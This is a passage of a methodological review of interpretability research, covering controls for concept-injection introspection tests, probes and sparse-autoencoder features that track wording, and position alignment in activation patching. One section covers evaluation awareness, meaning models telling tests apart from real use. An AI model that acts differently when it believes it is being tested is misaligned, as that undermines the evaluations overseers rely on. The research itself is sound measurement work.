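Hahami and colleagues then repeated the injections but asked factual questions whose answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and "Is the Earth flat?". At the same layer and strength, the score for these questions rose by 3.22. Subtracting one change from the other gives the net signal:

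net signal = change in detection score − change in control score = 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03

Suppose an injection adds g to the score of every yes/no question, and a further s only when the question is about injection. The detection score then rises by g + s and the control score by g, so subtracting the control rise from the detection rise leaves s. In this experiment s is practically zero, so essentially the whole rise of 3.19 would have occurred whatever the question.

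The result was the same at every layer. These are the average changes over the five strengths.

| Layer | Change in detection score | Change in control score | Net signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.66 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 | −0.02 |

Over all 40 settings, the mean net signal was −0.01 ± 0.03, and the changes in the detection and control scores had a correlation of 0.999. The mean matters more, because the correlation would be just as high if the detection score always rose twice as much as the control score.

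Hahami and colleagues conclude that injection makes the model more likely to answer "YES" to any yes/no question. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, because the average shift was towards "NO" for injections from layer 8 onwards. Even the injection at layer 0 left the score at −3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77, with "NO" still about twice as probable as "YES". The shift also may not be a preference for "YES", because the answer to every control question was no. An injection that only made the model less certain would also raise the score wherever the model had firmly favoured "NO", much as damage to a model can look like recovery in a patching experiment. Neither explanation involves the model detecting the injection, but questions whose answer is yes would distinguish them, because a preference for "YES" would raise the score on those questions and uncertainty would lower it.

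### Two conclusions from one set of figures

Three of the same researchers, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), report almost identical figures in a later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. For the same model and the same 40 settings, they find a correlation of 0.999 and a mean net signal of −0.006 ± 0.033. In the main text, they conclude that injection biases small models towards "yes" and that this bias confounds the yes/no test. In an appendix, they conclude from the same correlation and mean that the model is genuinely sensitive to the injection and has no general bias towards "yes".

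The main text and the appendix define the figure of −0.006 differently. In the main text, it is the change in the detection score minus the change in the control score, so a value near zero means that both scores changed by about the same amount. In the appendix, it is the change in the control score alone, so a value near zero means that the control score barely changed.

The numbers support the main text. If the control score had barely changed while the detection score rose, a correlation of 0.999 would require the large changes in the detection score to be almost exactly proportional to the tiny changes in the control score. The main text also agrees with the earlier paper, and its plot shows every setting on the line where the two changes are equal. The appendix describes a different experiment, with one control question and 12 settings at strengths of up to 250, so the figures may have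 ended up there by mistake.

### Tasks with no "yes" in the answer

Both papers also include tasks that a general shift towards "yes" cannot solve. In one task, the researchers inject a concept into one of ten sentences and compare the logits of the numbers 1 to 10 to see which sentence the model picks. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In the other task, the model has to identify which of two sentences received the stronger injection, and it was right up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance.

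This is good evidence that information about the injection reaches the output, though results from the best settings overstate the model's ability. When Hahami, Sinha and Jain averaged over all the layers and strengths in their own test, the 8B model identified the right sentence 16.8% of the time. It identified the stronger injection 44.1% of the time, which is below chance.

An intervention can also bias answers toward a particular sentence number. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention to the affected sentence more than to any other. The model might therefore favour that sentence's number after any question that asks for a number. The matching control would be to use the same injection and ask which sentence is the shortest.

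### Why a firm "no" can hide a shift

The artefact in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not show that larger models fail in the same way. Studies of larger models have used a wider range of controls, which rule out different explanations.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The detection question without an injection | The prompt alone leads the model to say yes |
| Questions with a fixed answer of no | The injection favours "yes" after any question |
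| Questions with a fixed answer of yes | The injection makes every answer less certain |
| Ambiguous questions | The injection shifts answers, but too little to overturn a firm one |
| Random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| False claims in the same wording as the detection question | The injection favours "yes" only after prompts of this kind |

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used several of these with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped injecting it before asking about it. The model could therefore use only what it had stored from the earlier text. They measured the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is".

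With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a text explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. On questions with a fixed answer of yes or no, it changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

That contrast is less decisive than it looks, because probabilities near 0% or 100% change little when logits change. If the model chose only between "yes" and "no", and an injection added 3.2 to the logit difference on every question, the probability of "yes" would rise by 46 percentage points where the model had been undecided but by only 0.1 points where the difference had been −10. To test for a general shift, researchers should compare changes in logits, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also plot, or include questions on which the model is undecided.

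For their six ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the average probability of "yes" was about 50% and moved by at most 8.0 points. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a gain of about 4.4 in log-odds, which would take a question from 50% to nearly 99%. A uniform shift toward "yes" is very unlikely to explain the result, unless the 50% average combines questions that get a firm "yes" with questions that get a firm "no".

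The probability of "yes" changed much more for a fourth group of questions, which have a definite answer of no that the model often gets wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?". It changed by up to 25.8 points, and with several versions of the prompt it changed more than for the question about injection. Injection therefore seems to affect any answer the model is unsure about, which may explain part of a rise in the detection score. The strongest result, the gain of 39.1 points, was still larger than any of these changes.

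In another experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector associated with broadly harmful behaviour. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 2.0 points for the detection question but by 16.6 points for the ambiguous control questions, so they did not count the rise as detection.

Runs without an injection are just as necessary. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the text that had helped the Qwen model, it reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

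### Random vectors of the same length

A large enough disturbance of any kind might change a model's answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by replacing each concept vector with random noise of the same length at every layer. Averaged over 16 versions of the prompt, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. In one version, however, noise raised it by 10.9 points, so testing a single prompt would not have been reliable.

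Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran the same kind of control on six models that accept images as well as text. They also measured how often each model named the concept correctly when the prompt asked about injected thoughts and when it asked only for the first word that came to mind. Four of the models gave these results.

| Model | Reports an injection, random vector | Reports an injection, concept vector | Names the concept, asked about thoughts | Names the concept, asked for any word |
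|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.0% | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.3% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.3% | 30.0% | 5.3% | not measurable |

LLaVA reported an injection almost as often with a random vector as with a concept vector, so most of its apparent detections didn't depend on the concept. Gemma never reported an injection with a random vector, and injecting a concept changed none of its answers to 100 unrelated questions from no to yes.

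The length has to match at each layer separately. In Gemma-3-27B, concept vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues set the length of each injection as a share of the activation it changes. Hahami and colleagues used the same absolute lengths at every layer of Llama. If Llama's activations also grow with depth, their injections at later layers were much weaker relative to the activations, which may be one reason they had little effect.

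Random vectors cannot replace control questions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, including one that raises the logit of "yes". A concept vector that happened to favour "yes" would therefore pass a comparison with random vectors. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a vector fitted to yes/no judgements of whether answers were correct raised the score for "Yes" by 2.39 logits per unit of strength, while random vectors moved it by 0.0001. The fitted vector's effect fell to 0.46 when B stood for yes and A for no.

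### False claims in the same wording

Plain factual questions can also fail to reveal a bias that depends on the prompt's wording. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%, and neither model reported one when there was no injection.

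They also asked 20 factual questions during injection. For most questions they normally answered "no", the models said "yes" in less than 3% of trials. The exceptions again suggest that injection makes uncertain answers less consistent. Qwen normally answered "yes" when asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds, but only 51.5% of the time during injection.

The results changed when the false claims had the same framing as the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. When they injected at one of the settings with good detection, it said yes 29% of the time. With a similar prompt about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16.3% of the time. At many layers, it was also as likely to report an injection into another model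 as into itself. Detection rates in the best layers were higher than any of these, so some of the detection effect remains, but much less than a comparison with the plain questions suggests.

Control prompts should also match the detection prompt in length. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between reports about the model itself and reports about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that the question about the model itself also got few "yes" answers when its prompt was as long as the one about the other model.

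Lederman and Mahowald's results are good evidence against a general preference for "yes" in these models. When they estimated the output from intermediate layers, injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" at least tenfold for the detection question, even in trials where the model then denied an injection. For the factual questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio or left it unchanged. A general rise would have been visible even where the model firmly favoured "no", because the ratio can increase many times over while the probability of "yes" stays close to zero.

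Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They find that injected concepts activate features that suppress later features, which would otherwise promote a default answer of "No". They also consider a general preference for "yes" hard to reconcile with their results.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Even if a "yes" depends on the injection, it may not depend on which concept the researcher injected. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen correctly identified the concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, far below its best detection rate. It named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply, the detection rate stayed about the same, but at later layers the model mentioned the right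 concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that correct guesses come from ordinary steering, which makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B fit this account, since the model reported 61.3% of injections but named the concept less often than when prompted for any word. The results for Gemma-3-27B fit it less well. That model named the concept correctly about nine times as often when prompted about injected thoughts, although the injection was the same.

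Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reduced the influence of steering by waiting until the injection had ended, then asking the model to identify the concept by its number in a shuffled list of nine. A tendency to output words related to the concept could not produce the right number. The activations in a late layer carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that this result shows only that the effects of an injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

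A "yes" may not be specific to changes in activations either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without intervening on its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two. In an experiment with only injected and normal trials, "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so no score for "yes" can distinguish between them.

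## Do the measures respond to the behaviour or to the words in the prompt?

Activation patching traces whatever differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so if the prompts differ in several ways, the patch may have carried any of those differences. Steering vectors and classifiers trained on activations have the same problem, because both start from a contrast between two sets of texts. The choice of prompts therefore largely determines whether a measure tracks refusal or just the vocabulary of dangerous requests.

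### What a pair of prompts isolates

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from a version of the indirect-object task: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". They list several ways to change the names, and each traces a different property.

| Names in the altered prompt | Right continuation | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names |
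| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, and its place in the sentence |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, but not its place |
| John and Mary … Alice | No clear answer | The fact that one name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | No clear answer | Everything relevant to the task |

In the original sentence, the indirect object is Mary, the second name. Changing only the giver to Mary makes John, the first name, the indirect object, so both the answer and its position change. Swapping the two names throughout changes the answer but keeps it in second position.

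A researcher could also change only the place, using "Mary and John … John". But the answer to both prompts would then be "Mary", so their logit differences would be nearly the same and the denominator of normalised recovery would be close to zero. A score built from the two names therefore can't be used to trace a property that can change without changing the answer.

### Pairs that stand for a behaviour

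Prompts for studying refusal usually differ in much more than one name. "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and "How do I bake a sponge cake?" differ in harmfulness, topic and nearly every content word. "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" and "How do I wash my neighbour's dog?" are closer, but a patch between them could still transfer information about the word "kill" rather than about harmfulness. Adding "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" helps separate the two, because it contains "kill" but is harmless.

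*False Sense of Security* (2025) tests probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, on telling malicious requests from harmless ones. With harmless examples from a dataset called Dolly and no control for surface patterns, the probes were at least 99.3% accurate on four sets of malicious requests. On cleaned versions of those sets, which control for surface patterns, accuracy fell to between 18% and 37%. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions and trigger words common in malicious requests.

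Studies of sycophancy often add a sentence to create social pressure. After "What is the capital of Australia?", the user might add "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney." This adds an opinion, but it also adds the word "Sydney", which attention heads like those in the indirect-object circuit may copy to the output. The logit of "Sydney" could rise without any tendency to agree with the user. A control prompt could add "My train leaves from Sydney" instead, which has the word but no opinion about the answer. (The extra sentence also makes the prompt longer, which complicates the matching of positions.)

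### Reasoning features and the word "wait"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it. Several groups have identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that are more active on written-out reasoning than on other text. Because such reasoning contains words like "wait" and "therefore", this method would also select a feature that detects only those words.

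Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether these features detect reasoning or the words in the text. They mainly used Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. They took reasoning text from two datasets, one of which consists entirely of difficult mathematics problems, and other text from a general collection. The two kinds of text therefore differed in subject matter and style as well as in reasoning.

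For each feature, they computed Cohen's d, the difference between its mean activations on the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each run. Then they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into non-reasoning text, for example by placing three at the start. They computed d again between the altered and the original text. They tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the largest effect. The last column gives the range over 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

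| Class | Effect of inserting tokens | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14% to 25% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of at least 0.05 | 10% to 55% |

The paper's headline figure is that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to tokens alone. This range combines the first three classes, so it includes small effects, and it leaves out some of the additional runs. The share was 43% in two runs on Gemma 2 models, and no Gemma 2 run had more than six features in the top class. When Ma and colleagues ranked candidates in two other ways, the share rose to 95% and 96%.

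A feature might pass this test because it detects a longer pattern than a few tokens. Ma and colleagues therefore gave up to 20 context-dependent features per run to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which guessed what each feature detects and tried to prove that it does not detect reasoning. It wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that activates the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning samples
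- Paraphrases of reasoning that keep the meaning but activate the feature to less than 5% of that maximum

The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each kind. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. It found none among the 248 features, and the additional runs produced none either. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

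This is strong evidence that a difference in activation doesn't by itself identify a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence that no such features exist, because someone who searches hard enough will find a few errors in almost any detector. Running the same ten rounds on a feature already known to be genuine would show how demanding the test is.

### Why a sparse code may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might favour words. In their simplified model, an activation h has one component along a fixed direction, for a recurring cue such as "wait". The rest is spread over many other directions, because the same reasoning can be phrased in many ways. The sparse code z minimises

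‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |z(i)|

where the columns of W are the dictionary's directions and λ sets the penalty for using them. If the directions are perpendicular and x(i) is the size of h along direction i, the solution moves every x(i) towards zero by λ/2 and removes those that are smaller than that.

Suppose the cue has size 1 and the reasoning component has a typical size of 1, spread at random over 100 directions, so each part is typically about 0.1. With a threshold of λ/2 = 0.3, the cue shrinks to 0.7, and a part of the reasoning component is kept only if it is more than three times its typical size. On average, the code keeps 49% of the cue's squared length and about 0.04% of the reasoning component's. This calculation relies on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is the question at issue, so the model can explain the experimental result but not support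 it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, address this by changing the SAE. They suspect that training an SAE to reconstruct single tokens encourages it to record words, so one of their versions encodes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They tested features for five kinds of reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, including backtracking, which means abandoning one plan for another. A passage can express backtracking without the word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and the word also appears in sentences unrelated to backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance".

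With the cue words removed from passages of backtracking, the new feature detected 66% of the passages, compared with under 5% for either of two token-level SAEs. This suggests that part of the negative result comes from looking at one token at a time. The 66% figure does not overturn that result, since the new feature missed a third of the passages and has not been tested with a search for counterexamples like Gemini 3 Pro's.

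An easier check is to measure how well the text alone separates the two classes. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning. But a classifier that used only word frequencies also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83. Three properties of the layout reached 0.70: the text's length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the answer was in a box. The features largely tracked whether the solution was finished.

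### Classifiers that track the format of a test

Prompt format causes a similar problem in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages and taken high accuracy as evidence of this ability. But benchmark questions also look different, with numbered options or a fixed layout, so a probe could be accurate by detecting only the format.

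To separate a prompt's source from its format, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real user requests as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions. She matched the lengths of the ordinary requests to those of the benchmark questions and removed answers that the rewriting had accidentally added. For prompts that belong to a test but look casual, she used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

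| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe's output followed the format almost perfectly. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone while keeping their layout barely changed the output, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style.

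Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the context once the format no longer revealed it, but the probe has probably learned to recognise MuTual instead. It flags every line of MuTual's everyday dialogue, although nothing in a single line shows that it comes from a test. It also flagged none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, which are test prompts too. Testing the probe on a casual-looking test that it had not seen in training would help show which explanation is right.

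In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test how well models themselves can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The best AUROC in 32 runs with different open-weight models was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508 on these prompts, about the level of guessing, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts.

Nayan and colleagues also paraphrased a set of questions about whether a model is under test or in use. Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8% on the paraphrased questions, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They see this as evidence of an internal representation that does not depend on format. The probe worked without the original wording, but a paraphrase keeps the topic of a question, which may be enough to classify it. Varying format and context independently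 is a harder test.

### Does "thinks" change the answer?

A study of false beliefs applies a crossed design to a token metric. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David returns, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". A model that tracks what David knows should favour "garage", but it should favour "fridge" if David had watched Marta move the wine.

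Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 open-weight models. Their score was the log-probability of the starting location minus that of the final one. Trott and a partly different group of colleagues had written the passages for a study published in 2023, producing 16 versions of each of 12 stories by crossing four factors:

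- Whether the character saw the object being moved
- Whether the last sentence says that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it
- Which location the passage mentions first
- Which location it mentions last

The character's knowledge affected the score in 14 of the 41 models, always in the correct direction. The best models favoured the correct location in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people. The sample did not include closed frontier models, which may do better.

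The verb had its own effect. Most models favoured the starting location more after "thinks" than after "looks for", and in the median model the odds of favouring it were about 2.9 times as high. The verb affected people's answers almost as strongly, with odds about 2.8 times as high after "thinks".

Because both verbs occur equally often with each state of knowledge, the verb's effect cancels when Trott and colleagues estimate the effect of knowledge. It would not cancel in a pair of passages that used "thinks" in the false-belief passage and "looks for" in the other. Both the false belief and the verb would then raise the score, and a patch between the passages could transfer information about the verb. Trott and colleagues did not report whether the two factors interact, that is, whether the verb matters more when the character has a false belief.

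### Crossing wording with behaviour

A researcher can use the same approach for refusal. Suppose a model writes full replies to four groups of requests, refusing two groups and answering the other two. In each pair, one group contains alarming words such as "kill" and the other doesn't. The invented figures below are the average log-odds that a reply begins with a typical refusal opening.

| | Alarming words | Neutral words |
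|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 6 | 0 |
| Model answers | 1 | −3 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the score when only that factor changes:

effect of behaviour = ½ [(6 − 1) + (0 − (−3))] = 4

effect of wording = ½ [(6 − 0) + (1 − (−3))] = 5

The interaction is the difference between the effect of behaviour with alarming words and with neutral words:

interaction = (6 − 1) − (0 − (−3)) = 2

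A researcher who compared only alarming requests that the model refuses with neutral requests that it answers would find a difference of 6 − (−3) = 9. This is the sum of the two main effects, and more than half of it comes from the wording. The interaction does not appear in this comparison.

An interaction also depends on the scale of the score. In log-odds, refusal makes a difference of 5 with alarming words and 3 with neutral ones. In probabilities, the difference is 27 percentage points with alarming words (99.8% versus 73%) and 45 with neutral ones (50% versus 4.7%), so the interaction changes sign. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they interpret the interaction.

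The most informative pair for patching is on the other diagonal of the table. The researcher patches activations from an alarmingly worded request that the model answers, such as "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?", into a neutrally worded request that it refuses. An activation that carries the reason for refusing will lower the score, because there is no such reason in the source prompt. An activation that carries alarming vocabulary will raise it. The unpatched scores, 1 and 0, are so close that it is better to report the raw changes than the normalised recovery.

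### What each control can rule out

Filling all four cells takes work, and some combinations are hard to write. Researchers often use simpler controls, which rule out different explanations.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: new words, same meaning | The score depends on the particular words | It depends on the topic, the format or anything else the paraphrase keeps |
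| Matched vocabulary: same words, different meaning | The presence of the words is enough | It depends on their order or on a familiar phrase |
| Token insertion: the suspect words in unrelated text | A few words are enough, if the score does not move | It depends on a longer pattern, or the inserted words were too few |

Evidence that a measure responds to wording rather than behaviour can also have other explanations. A paraphrase may lower the refusal score because it makes the request milder, so the researcher should check that the model still refuses it. Inserted words may raise the score because they make the text odd, and inserting unrelated words of similar frequency would test that.

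One can object that these controls treat words as confounds when they are often legitimate evidence. A model learns what a request is about from its words, and a person who hears "poison" and "neighbour's dog" in one sentence is right to be alarmed. The word "thinks" also influenced people in the study by Trott and colleagues, who suggest that the verb implies some doubt about the belief. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that wording can be a real part of how reasoning is expressed.

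How much a score's sensitivity to wording matters depends on the claim. Suppose a component responds to "kill" in any context, and the model refuses to explain how to kill weeds. The component is a cause of refusal in this model, even if the refusal is a mistake, and a score that rises with the word is measuring the behaviour correctly. The claim that the component represents harmfulness would still be false. If the model explains how to kill the weeds but the score rises anyway, the score is tracking the word rather than refusal. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by reading the replies. Small differences in score between prompts with the same outcome are not necessarily errors, since a model may refuse one request firmly and another only narrowly.

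## Which positions correspond when two prompts differ in length?

Positions are easy to align when two prompts have the same length and differ in one word, because the fifth token of one corresponds to the fifth token of the other. This rule fails when a word splits into more tokens than its replacement or when the researcher adds a sentence. Both are common in prompts about refusal and sycophancy.

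### Matching positions by number

Suppose a model splits "Louvre" into two tokens and "Colosseum" into four. A researcher patches activations from "The Louvre is in the city of" into "The Colosseum is in the city of". The table shows which token supplies the activation for each position, depending on where the researcher starts counting.

| Position | Token in the Colosseum prompt | Source token, counting from the start | Source token, counting from the end |
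|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | none |
| 2 | Col | Lou | none |
| 3 | os | vre | The |
| 4 | se | is | Lou |
| 5 | um | in | vre |
| 6 | is | the | is |
| 7 | in | city | in |
| 8 | the | of | the |
| 9 | city | none | city |
| 10 | of | none | of |

If positions are matched by counting from the start, the patch at "um", the end of the landmark's name, copies an activation from the word "in". The final token, where the model predicts the city, receives no activation. If the patch at "um" has no effect, the researcher may conclude that the end of the name carries no information about the landmark, although the patch never copied an activation from the end of "Louvre".

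An activation can also encode its token's position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the input, so an activation copied from position 3 to position 5 still contains information about position 3. Llama and Qwen models instead use the distance between tokens when they compute attention, so their activations do not contain the position in this direct form. They may still encode that the relevant name is, for example, the second one in the prompt. If the other prompt has an extra sentence with another name, the second name is the wrong one, even if the researcher paired tokens by role.

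In most experiments, researchers need to align token positions both to match the tokens of each clean prompt with those of its corrupted partner and to average the results over many pairs. Different pairs may vary in length even when the two prompts within each pair have the same length.

### Making the lengths equal

The usual solution is to allow only replacements with the same number of tokens, as Zhang and Nanda do. This assumes that such a replacement can switch the behaviour on or off. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits without corrupted prompts, suitable prompt pairs can be constructed for templated tasks such as the indirect-object task, but this is much harder for natural text or behaviour with several steps.

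Equal-length replacement also restricts which prompts a study can cover. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how models recover from corrupted inputs. Its patching analysis includes replaced and misspelled words but omits corruptions that drop text or insert distractors, because these change the token count. Requiring equal lengths would also exclude sycophancy prompts that add a user's opinion.

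Keeping only prompts of equal length can bias the sample on the property being studied. *What's in a Name?* (2026) investigates whether models judge drugs by parts of their names. It uses four versions of each prompt, some with invented name parts, and keeps a set only if the names and the full prompts have the same number of tokens in all four. A further filter removes sets in which the behaviour barely differs between the two extreme versions, leaving 168 sets. How a model splits a name into tokens depends on which parts are familiar, so the remaining names may not be typical in how familiar their parts are.

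Researchers can also pad the shorter prompt. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of models distilled from DeepSeek R1, adds padding tokens at the start of each segment so that corresponding segments end at the same position. Because padding can change the predicted answer, the study discards samples whose absolute logit difference exceeds 5 after alignment.

### Keeping to one template

A template fixes the wording around a few slots. If all the words used in a given slot have the same number of tokens, every position has the same role in every prompt, and the researcher can average over the whole dataset.

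Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used this approach in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. The prompt contains a document and a question, and instructs the model to add "[1]" after information taken from the document. In one run, the document contains the answer, for example "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the other, it contains an irrelevant fact whose subject and object match those of the relevant fact in token length. The score is the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of the full stop, measured right after the answer.

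Van Dort and Heuss restricted the patching to examples with a single template, which kept positions uniform, and to cases where the model clearly preferred the bracket in one run and the full stop in the other. Patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the preference for a citation, although the question is identical in both runs. They infer that this activation marks the entity as one the document has mentioned. If the word's position had varied between prompts, averaging by position number would have mixed its effect with those of neighbouring words.

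However, the result may hold only for that template. Van Dort and Heuss tested this by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several documents, multiplying these outputs by 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore have some influence outside the template, though the model still almost always failed. The test also concerns components rather than positions, so it does not show whether the second mention of an entity has the same role in other prompts.

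Text that the model writes before its answer can also shift the positions of later tokens in a template. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied choices between earlier and later rewards. They chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 partly to avoid this shift, because it doesn't write out a block of thoughts before answering.

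### Labelling a few roles

When prompts come from several templates, researchers can label a few tokens by hand and ignore the rest. For the indirect-object task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified five roles that occur in all their templates: the indirect object, the subject's first mention, the token after it, the subject's second mention and the final token. Researchers can then average an effect at the subject's second mention over sentences where that token falls at different positions.

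Matching positions by label assumes that everything important happens at a labelled token and that each label covers a single role. In *What's in a Name?*, patching the medical model Meditron3 had a peak effect of 0.0035 at the first token of the subject's name, 0.176 at the last token of the name and 0.273 at the last token of the prompt. The effect was about fifty times larger at the last token of the name than at the first, so a single label for the whole name would have hidden this difference.

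Some studies label positions more broadly to cover more varied prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, averages its results over the positions before, at and after the word in question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues match the markers between sections of the prompt and interpolate linearly between them. For example, if two markers are at positions 10 and 20 in one prompt and at 10 and 30 in the other, position 15 in the first corresponds to position 20 in the second. This pairing makes sense only if the text between the markers develops at the same rate relative to its length in both prompts.

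### Counting from the end

If two prompts share an ending, as chat prompts usually do, researchers can match their tokens without labels by counting back from the end. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) examines how a learned prefix changes a model's judgements of syllogisms. A prefix of length m moves every later token forward by m places, so the study pairs token i of the ordinary prompt with token i + m of the prefixed one, which is equivalent to counting from the end. The prefix tokens have no counterparts in the ordinary prompt, so the study leaves their activations unpatched.

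Counting positions from the end of the prompt fails for tokens that come before an insertion. If the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" after a question, the researcher has to count from the start for tokens before the added sentence and from the end for tokens after it. The added sentence's own tokens have no counterpart in the other prompt, and the model can still attend to them during the patched run.

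A fixed offset can also refer to different words in different models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", followed by a comma and a line break. Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine the comma and the line break into one token, so "fright" is one position before that token. Gemma-3 uses two tokens, so "fright" is two positions before the line break.

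In Gemma-3-27B, patching the comma had almost no effect on the rhyme at any layer, but patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme in up to 96% of completions for one pair of prompts. A researcher who reused the Qwen offset would have patched the comma and might have concluded that Gemma does not use the rhyme word.

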